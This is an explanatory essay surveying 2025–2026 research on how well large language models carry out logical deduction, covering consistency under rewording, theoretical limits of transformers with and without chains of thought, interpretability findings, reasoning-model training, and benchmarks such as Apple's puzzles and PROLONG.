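In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow redefined terms, using 30 short questions about digital circuits. In the algebra of circuits, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One question defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. The usual meaning gives B, but the new definition turns the expression into A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or not-A holds. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, used the new definition.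 But Claude failed a question that said a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. It pointed out that NAND gates do not work this way and answered with the standard behaviour.

That reply may be the most helpful, since a person who writes such a sentence has probably confused NAND with AND. Thota and colleagues counted it as an error because the prompt had defined the gate. Claude and ChatGPT each correctly answered six of the seven questions with redefined terms, and Gemini answered five. The sample is too small to rank the models, but strong models still made this mistake on one-line problems.

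*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics (2025)* describes a larger test. The models received the formal rules of a miniature programming language and had to work out what a program would do. One version swapped the meanings of operators such as plus and minus, so that 7 + 2 came to 5. Another used rare symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script for the operations. Some models used the rules well when they matched ordinary programming, but accuracy fell sharply when the rules changed. Only one of the 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on all the tasks, and even it failed on programs with nested loops and complicated branching, according to *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, a summary by the researchers' institute, CosmicAI.

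Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so these results do not show how well the newest models do. LLMs also split each rare symbol into several tokens, so some errors may come from misreading the symbols. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) avoids this problem by using only symbols that are single tokens. Real code can pose a similar challenge, since Python and C++ let programmers redefine operators like the plus sign.

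### One rule, growing problems

Short problems no longer reveal much about the best models. For 99.0% of the syllogisms that Poddar and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions. One way to keep a rewording test informative is to make the problems larger without changing the rule, as Jiang and Zhai (2026) did in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (knowing a rule) and performance (behaviour on a particular occasion). For them, a model is competent only if it correctly answers every problem the rule covers, at any size and in any equivalent wording. A finite test can prove that a model fails this standard, but not that it meets it.

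The problems use the rule that if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Cara, then Amy is in front of Cara. A program lines up between 4 and 1,024 people, states who stands in front of whom for each pair of neighbours, shuffles these statements, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. It then writes a second version of the same problem by reversing the wording of some statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffling the names and statements again. There are 200 pairs of problems for each size, with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

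A model's average accuracy equals the share of pairs in which it gets both versions right plus half the share in which it gets only one right, so models with the same average can differ in how often they get both right. A model with 73% accuracy on each version could get both right in as many as 73% of pairs, if it always solved the same problems, or in as few as 46%.

On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%. These figures imply that it solved about 69% of the reworded versions overall, and about 73% of those whose original version it had solved. At this size, success on one wording was therefore only weakly related to success on the other. On lines of four people, it got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs.

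Some of this inconsistency would occur without any rewording, because the models chose their words partly at random. But Jiang and Zhai found that, compared with only shuffling the statements, rewording all of them as well lowered the rate at which the two answers agreed by 12.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.7 points for GPT-5. Their sample prompt has one statement the wrong way round, which leaves the answer undetermined. This is probably a misprint, because GPT-4.1 could hardly have done so well on short lines if the program often made this mistake.

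GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had to answer yes or no immediately in this test. GPT-5.4 was also tested at several effort levels, which control the length of its chain of thought. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original and reworded versions.

| GPT-5.4's effort setting | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
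| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

With a long chain of thought, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on both wordings up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people and high effort, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the other wording. Guessing would score 50%. Its chains of thought were similar in length, at about 15,000 and 17,000 tokens, and it never ran out of tokens.

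Length alone may not explain this drop, because the method of rewording also changed. Up to 1,024 people, the program reworded one unbroken stretch of the line. At 2,048, it reworded each statement with a probability of one half, which mixed the two forms throughout. For most of the models and relations that Jiang and Zhai tested both ways on shorter lines, mixing the forms lowered accuracy, by up to 7.7 points. The 29-point difference between the two wordings at 2,048 people is still a failure to follow the logic, since both versions describe the same lines.

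Jiang and Zhai point out that a shortcut can solve the task. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, each of whom appears in only one statement. If the only statement about Amy puts her in front of somebody, she must be at the front, and the other statements are not needed. The task therefore cannot show how accuracy depends on proof depth. GPT-5.4 may have succeeded with 1,024 people without carrying out a thousand-step deduction, and it may have failed with 2,048 because it had trouble finding or reading the right statement, not because it lost track in a long deduction.

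Jiang and Zhai also replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9% across all sizes, partly because it now answered yes 78% of the time, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. With invented direction words, such as "vorpward" and "morpward", the Qwen models' answers to the two versions agreed no more often than chance, even though the prompt explained how the two words were related. Other models had similar trouble with redefined operators.

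A second test used invented words and wrote each problem in two versions. The original stated rules as "If a and b, then c", and the other as "c holds whenever a and b hold". Eight models, including GPT-5, answered without working through the problem. GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90.0% of pairs with four rules and 36.0% with 32 rules. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four percentage points of guessing on the original version.

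Training can make a model less dependent on particular words, but the method matters. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on relations such as seniority, then tested it on "in front of" and "behind", which it had not practised. Training on examples with correct answers gave it perfect scores on the practised relations but almost no improvement on the new one. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the new relation from 55.6% to 81.2%, although its answers on long lines remained inconsistent. The two methods used different data and amounts of computation, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The result does fit the pattern that reasoning models, which learn mostly by reinforcement learning, depend less on wording than the models of 2023.

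### People make some of the same mistakes

A common reply to this evidence is that people are biased too. They accept the argument about roses, most of them choose the wrong cards in the Wason task, and Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns in people and models. People and models also perform similarly when they learn rules from examples. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports on a Brown University experiment in which GPT-4 and human volunteers worked out hidden rules about coloured shapes. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 was right 90.8% of the time by the end, and the volunteers 93.2%.

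The reply refutes the claim that a model doesn't reason at all if content affects its answers, since by that standard people don't reason either. It is also a reason to compare models and people under similar conditions. People do worse when they have to answer immediately than when they have paper and time. GPT-5.4 likewise scored 77.1% on lines of up to 1,024 people when it couldn't write out its reasoning and 99.9% when it could.

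But people do not share all of these weaknesses. Chen and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people preferred some orders of premises to others, but the order did not greatly affect their success at simple deductions. A person who has just learned who composed a piece of music can name the composer when given the piece, or the piece when given the composer. Although 30 is a more common number than 29, people usually have no more trouble counting 29 letters than 30, whereas GPT-4 answered 30 for both. Wu and colleagues expect that people given enough time could also cope with unfamiliar rules, such as those of base 9, though they did not test this.

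The reply is also irrelevant when somebody has to rely on the answer. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it does not help the customer that a human clerk might have made the same mistake. Different clerks also tend to make different mistakes, while a company that uses one model for every claim can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The company can look for such mistakes in advance by giving the model the same cases in several wordings. Human review protects less against belief bias than against most other errors, because a reviewer with the same bias is least likely to question an invalid argument when its conclusion sounds right.

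## How can a program that predicts the next word carry out an inference?

Predicting the next word sometimes requires an inference. Suppose a new text states that every tenant with a dog pays a deposit and that Mr Hall is a tenant with a dog, and continues "Mr Hall therefore has to pay a". The most probable next word is "deposit", and a network that combines the two statements will give it a higher probability than one that doesn't. But a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. Models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which is probably the main reason GPT-5.4 was so much better at ordering people in a line when it could write out its reasoning.

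### What happens before the model writes a word

Almost all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant every earlier token is and adds a weighted average of the earlier tokens' contents to the token's vector. Then a small network processes each vector separately and can combine the information that attention has gathered. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

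Developers choose the number of layers when they design a model. GPT-3, for example, has 96. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that each layer can use only the results of the layer below, so a forward pass can carry out no more successive steps than the model has layers. A longer prompt increases the work done in parallel but not the number of successive steps.

This doesn't mean that a model can draw only one conclusion per layer, as an example with five implications shows:

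> If the alarm rings, the guard wakes. If the pump fails, the water stops. If the guard wakes, the dog barks. If the boiler overheats, the alarm rings. If the water stops, the boiler overheats. The pump has failed. Does the dog bark?

If the model has to answer immediately, the obvious method is to look up the rules one after another. It finds the rule about the pump and gets "the water stops", uses that to find the rule about the water, and so on. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the five lookups have to happen in successive groups of layers. Joining rules in parallel takes fewer steps. In the first round, the network combines each rule with the one that continues it, which links the pump's failure directly to the boiler overheating. The combined rules cover up to four implications after the second round and all five after the third. Each round can double the length covered,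 so ten rounds would be enough for a chain of a thousand.

Even the clever method needs more layers as the chain grows, and a model may not learn it in training. The model may instead learn a shortcut, such as answering yes because most puzzles of this kind have that answer.

If the model can write out its steps, it might produce this:

> The pump has failed, so the water stops. The water has stopped, so the boiler overheats. The boiler has overheated, so the alarm rings. The alarm has rung, so the guard wakes. The guard has woken, so the dog barks. Yes.

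Once the model has written "the water stops", those words are part of the text it reads in the next forward pass. To continue, it only has to find the one rule that begins with the water stopping. The work per pass stays the same however long the chain is, because the text serves as working memory, but the model needs about 50 forward passes instead of one. A mistake also becomes part of the text, and later steps may build on it. When several rules apply at once, the model has to choose the useful one, which GPT-3 often failed to do.

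### What theorists have proved

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve with different numbers of intermediate tokens. The first row of the table is an earlier result they built on.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve, in plain words | Formal claim |
|---|---|---|
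| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve | The problems lie in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| About log n | Little more than with none | The problems lie in L, the class solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least everything that requires keeping track of one of a fixed number of states while reading the input | The problems include all regular languages |
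| A power of n, such as n² | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is also a power of n | The problems are exactly the class P |

Two of the problems they discuss are forms of deduction. One asks whether one-way links connect two points in a network. This is the same as asking whether rules like those about the pump, but with branches, lead from one fact to another. Transformers can solve it with about n² intermediate tokens, but not with log n or fewer. The other problem uses rules with several conditions, such as "if a and b, then c", and also becomes solvable when the number of intermediate tokens is a power of n. The claims about what transformers cannot do depend on conjectures, for example that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. Most specialists believe this, but it was unproved in August 2026.

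The proof for the third row describes a model that works much like the one that wrote out the pump example. For example, to follow a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, such a model writes a token for the current arrangement after each instruction. In the next pass, it reads that token, uses attention to fetch the next instruction from the prompt, and writes the new arrangement. To imitate a full computer, the model writes down each change to the computer's memory and uses attention to find the latest change at the place it needs to read.

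Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar contrast for school mathematics. One task is to evaluate an expression with brackets. They keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, so that every number fits in a single token. With the prime 11, a written solution of (2 + 3) × 4 goes to 5 × 4 and then to 9. Their first theorem assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. It states that if the number of layers is fixed and the width grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, then at some length no transformer of that size can always give the answer directly. Their second theorem states that a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a constant width can write out the correct solution at every length. Feng and colleagues explain the difference by the model's "effective depth", which grows with the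 length of the chain because each token the model writes goes back in as input.

He and colleagues tested the cups problem with small transformers, most of which had four layers. The networks had to combine between 8 and 128 rearrangements, each drawn from a set of 60. Networks trained to write the running result after each step solved problems of every length. Those trained to answer directly did well on short problems, but their accuracy collapsed on long ones, although networks with more layers handled longer problems before this happened. When He and colleagues erased a finished chain of running results and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing.

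They also erased the chains of open reasoning models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Putting the sentences of the chain in random order did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. A finished chain usually contains the answer, so the model can read it off in one pass. The drops show how much these models rely on their chains, though a model trained to answer directly might do better without one than they did. The drops don't show that the chain contains the real reasons for the answer, since even an unreadable chain could store intermediate results.

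These theorems all concern inputs that can grow without limit, so they don't give the input length at which a particular model will fail. A proof that a transformer can solve a problem means only that some setting of its internal numbers works. Merrill and Sabharwal construct such a setting by hand, for a slightly idealised network, and warn that training may not find it. The limits apply however a model was trained, because no setting gets past them.

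The evidence on learning is mixed. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks. Those trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and could solve somewhat longer problems than they had seen in training. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on worked multiplications, but it did not learn to multiply longer numbers, even though multiplication is in P and so some transformer with a chain of thought can do it at any length. Theorists have since tried to prove results about learning, as in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

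### What researchers have seen inside models

A model could answer two-step questions correctly without taking two steps, for instance if the same questions appeared in its training data. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Then they traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt.

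One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check that the model used this route, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, it produced "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. However, they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

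The same study found that a model that writes one word at a time can work towards a later one. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and changing those features changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

*A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google, studies a task closer to logic. Three models received problems with two rules and three facts, and had to write a short proof and the answer. One such problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. The first word of the proof is the hardest, because the model has to find the right rule and the deciding fact before it writes anything. In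 this example the first word is "A", because A being true is enough to make C true.

The researchers replaced the activity of individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention, with their activity on a prompt that asked about the other rule. If this pushed the model towards the other answer, the head mattered. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, four groups of heads worked in sequence:

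- A head in layer 19 found the rule about the variable in question, and put over 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion.
- A head in layer 23 moved this information to the place where the answer would begin.
- A head in layer 26 attended mainly to the relevant fact.
- A head in layer 30 picked the variable to write, with about 80% of its attention on the right one.

The model has 42 layers, so applying one rule once took up about a quarter of them. The heads also did little until the model had read the question, which left even less room for further steps. That is one reason to expect trouble with five implications at once. This version of Gemma wrote correct proofs for about 83% of the "or" problems, and the smaller Mistral-7B did so for about 70%.

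The heads in Gemma selected the fact that the rule required, unlike the copying mechanism behind the lunch-and-dinner argument. But the finding covers one template with five variables, and the method of Lindsey and colleagues gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their tracing also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to some words more than others. They describe their cases as proofs that a mechanism exists. Nobody knows what share of a model's answers comes from steps like these rather than from shortcuts.

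### How far models get without writing

Researchers describe questions like the one about Dallas by the number of "hops" from one fact to the next. Models have often learned both facts but still fail to combine them. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that a model may retrieve the intermediate concept correctly, but its later layers may not use it. One possible reason is that the model retrieves the concept too late, after the layers that could have used it to look up the next fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues against the idea that successive layers handle successive hops.

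Familiar facts are easier to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. When both facts were invented, the models failed unless the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. The ability also appears late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years that they had to work out through another person. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most models did little better than guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of the larger models' advantage.

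The largest models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that, on a new set of questions, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", and 34% of three-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off completely, so answers with visible reasoning were marked wrong, though there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

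GPT-6 Astra went considerably further in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test in which the model had to answer with its first token. In one group of questions, the model had to work out which inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each successive version used one more hop to identify the city.

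| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so small differences mean little. But Astra's accuracy fell with each additional hop, as expected if a pass can fit only a limited amount of sequential work. The post describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs its text through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, presents this kind of reuse as an alternative to adding layers. The post estimates that the total depth is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and suggests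 that looping helps because the model can look up facts stored in its early layers more than once. The theorems still apply to a model that loops a fixed number of times, because its depth doesn't grow with the problem.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the same ability on 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 solved half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time had doubled about every year since 2019, and they extrapolated that it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. According to the LessWrong post, early indications for GPT-6 Astra were already about 30 minutes. Progress was faster when models wrote out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of about six months for software tasks, and attribute most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

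### How developers train reasoning models

A chain of thought helps only if the model writes useful steps. Pretraining teaches a model to write steps like those in its training text, and people seldom publish their false starts and checks. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known numerical answer or programming tasks with tests.

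The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known account of this method in Nature in September 2025. It trained R1-Zero from a base model without showing it any worked solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had kept its reasoning separate from that answer. Training then made the tokens in the better attempts more probable and the tokens in the worse ones less probable.

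DeepSeek's algorithm scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly in only some of its attempts.

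During this training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for high scorers on the AMC, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains became much longer, and it began to check its work and go back to try another approach, often after writing "wait". No one had shown it how. Attempts that included such checks presumably reached the right answer more often, so training made them more common. Saparov and He had failed to teach earlier models this kind of search with examples in the prompt.

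OpenAI had reported a similar jump for o1 a year earlier, but with far less detail about the method. GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the same AIME problems, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also found that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question.

Although this reward doesn't directly penalize faulty steps, valid steps still have an advantage because they lead to right answers more often. If valid attempts succeed 90% of the time and faulty ones 10%, valid attempts earn the reward nine times as often. The advantage is smaller on questions that are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which many questions in law or business don't have.

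R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, because the reward did not depend on whether people could follow them. To make R1, the model it released to the public, DeepSeek added training on a small number of readable examples and then further rounds of reinforcement learning.

As He and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning can change what a model writes in its chain of thought, but not the limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

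### Reasoning effort and what it costs

Many reasoning models have an effort setting like GPT-5.4's. Raising it usually improves accuracy, but by less at each step. On the lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 got most of the improvement at low effort.

Each token of the chain requires a forward pass, and providers generally charge for it as they do for the tokens of the answer. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, one of GPT-5.4's 15,000-token chains about a line of 2,048 people costs 15 cents, while the yes or no that follows costs a thousandth of a cent. At 10,000 questions a day, the chains would cost $1,500 and the answers 10 cents, not counting the cost of reading the questions. The user also has to wait while the model writes the chain one token at a time.

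These token requirements also limit what the theorems mean in practice. A problem that needs n² intermediate tokens would take 100 million tokens for a 10,000-token document. Merrill and Sabharwal consider chains this long probably impractical for large models.

Stronger models can do more work in each pass, so they should need a shorter chain of reasoning. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without writing out any reasoning, solved half of the questions for which the older reasoning model o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. *Physics of Language Models* notes that if a model can combine two hops in each step it writes, a chain of the same length could in principle cover twice as many hops.

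### When written reasoning helps and when it hurts

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), a Harvard study, found that writing out a proof helped language models less when the proof was long. The researchers generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a proof that it is true or false. They then trained two versions of several open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. One version learned to write the proof before answering "true" or "false", and the other to answer immediately. They trained both versions on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

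The title refers to the shapes of two kinds of task. A boule is a broad, round loaf, and stands for many varied problems that take relatively few steps. A baguette stands for problems with little variety and many steps. Tong and colleagues used two sets of each kind:

- **Broad and shallow:** statements of every kind, and statements built only from "if".
- **Narrow and deep:** statements that ask whether something occurs in a list joined by "or", and versions of the pigeonhole principle. This principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. It is easy to see but can take an extremely long formal proof.

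The models that wrote proofs generally did better on the broad sets, especially when they were large. The models that answered directly did better on the narrow sets, by up to 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole statements. The proof-writing models made fewer wrong judgements overall, but on the deep sets they often failed to finish their proofs and so gave no verdict. Their correct verdicts did not always come with valid proofs.

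The results on the "or" statements are less surprising than they sound, because attention can search a list in a single pass. The formal proof is long because it goes through the list item by item, but the problem is not really sequential. On the pigeonhole statements, the direct models may have learned to recognise true and false cases by some pattern in the set. A high score there is weak evidence of deduction, since the test scored only the verdict.

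To see whether the pattern appears elsewhere, Tong and colleagues studied a simpler task in which one-layer transformers had to judge whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. As the number of chains grew, the direct model's accuracy on longer distances fell roughly with the square of that number, while the model that listed the intermediate symbols stayed accurate. When the chains grew longer, the direct model had the advantage, because it needed vectors only twice as long to learn chains twice as long, while the other model needed vectors four times as long. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, explains that a long written chain dilutes the information the model needs to answer.

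Unlike reasoning models, the models in the experiment learned to copy fixed proofs, including the dead ends of the program that found them, and never learned by reinforcement which steps were worth writing. Reasoning models have since produced very long correct outputs, such as a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5. Many practical problems are also varied and deep, so a model that answers directly is likely to fail on them too. For such problems, Tong and colleagues expect that improving how models handle long chains will help more than leaving the chain out.

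## How long a chain of deduction can the models of 2026 sustain?

The models of 2026 have no single limit on the length of a deduction, because length is only part of what makes one hard. In tests from 2026, small models that run on a home computer followed 128 simple implications in a row, while GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, often failed on proofs with a depth of 20. Depth counts only the steps on the longest path to the conclusion, and in a proof with many branches most of the steps are on other paths.

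### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 a group at Apple published a widely discussed argument that reasoning models break down on long problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
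- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks, as in the planning problems that GPT-4 mostly failed.

Shojaee and colleagues used a simulator to check every move. To see what a long chain of thought adds, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but doesn't write a long chain.

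On the smallest puzzles, the models that answered directly did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. They did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large puzzles both kinds of model scored zero, however many tokens they had. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which their accuracy collapsed, and then wrote less. On two puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method into the prompt so that a model only had to carry out the steps, but this did not help.

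A constant error rate per move would not produce such a sharp drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk towers. If it solved 95% of them, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66% of the eight-disk towers. Instead, almost none of the eight-disk solutions in its chain of thought were correct.

The same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models had scored zero for not solving it. Listing the moves for 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 82,000 tokens, at about ten per move, but the models could write at most 64,000. Lawsen admits that most models collapsed well before 13 disks, and suggests that they cut their lists short. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid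 making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure. He also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the errors usually came early. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255, only about 400 tokens into the list. To test whether choosing tokens at random caused the errors, they had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It then failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with random choice.

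Cutting a list of moves short does not explain a wrong move near its start. Lawsen's objections also do not apply to River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got no further than the fourth. The reasoning models of early 2025 therefore made mistakes on short, solvable puzzles, even when given the method. Their success at writing a program does not contradict this, since a person who can program long division may still make mistakes when doing it by hand. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

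The suggestion that reasoning models had met "fundamental barriers" has not held up, as GPT-5's 1,729-step plan showed later in 2025. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Microsoft study of GPT-4 and later joined OpenAI, has said that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer have the fault. He has a stake in the matter, and his claim concerns the Apple puzzles; GPT-5.5 did break down on another kind of deduction.

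### Proofs that branch

In October 2026, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, presented a test called PROLONG. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. One of their examples goes like this in plain words:

> An employee may use a system if it is approved for them and they have completed security training. A system is approved for an employee if it is authorised and the employee is verified. Employees are verified if they have passed a background check, and they pass the check if their identity is confirmed. The HR portal is authorised. Alice has completed the training, and her identity is confirmed. May Alice use the HR portal?

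One can answer by working backwards from the question. Alice needs the training, which she has, and approval. Approval requires that the portal is authorised, which it is, and that Alice is verified. To be verified, she needs a background check, which requires a confirmed identity, which she has. So the answer is yes. The longest path passes through four rules, giving a proof depth of 4.

The rules in PROLONG are no more complicated than these, but they use meaningless names, and some swap the order of the two objects they relate. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so a solver never has to abandon one route and try another. Each of the 1,200 programs comes with a provable question and an unprovable one, so guessing scores 50%. For the unprovable question, the generator copies the facts for other objects and alters one of them.

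Rules with several conditions make a proof grow quickly with depth. If every rule had two conditions, and each condition needed its own rule, the number of rules would double at every level. A proof of depth 4 would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 rules, one of depth 10 would need 1,023, and one of depth 22 would need over four million. PROLONG grows more slowly, because only one branch has to reach the full depth and the others end at a random earlier level, but each extra level beyond depth 10 still adds about 30% to the text. The table gives the size of a typical program.

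| Proof depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

Every rule is necessary for the proof, so a "yes" answer depends on about 230 separate statements at depth 10 and about 5,600 at depth 22. A standard Prolog interpreter solves the largest cases in about half a second.

All eight models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on shallow proofs, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 but scored 67% at depth 20, which a model could get by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest.

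As the proofs grew deeper, most of the models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. This is probably because a proof needs every fact it relies on, so a model that overlooks a single line in a long program will conclude that the statement cannot be proved. The two Qwen3.5 models instead ran out of tokens before they answered.

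This drift also makes the correct "unprovable" answers less impressive. GPT-5.5 recognised 84 of the 100 unprovable statements at depth 22, but it correctly identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 it claimed that something was missing when the program does support it, in 15 its explanation was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasons. These counts are approximate because an LLM sorted the cases using the summaries that OpenAI provides in place of GPT-5.5's full chain of thought. Still, many of the correct answers do not appear to have come from a sound proof.

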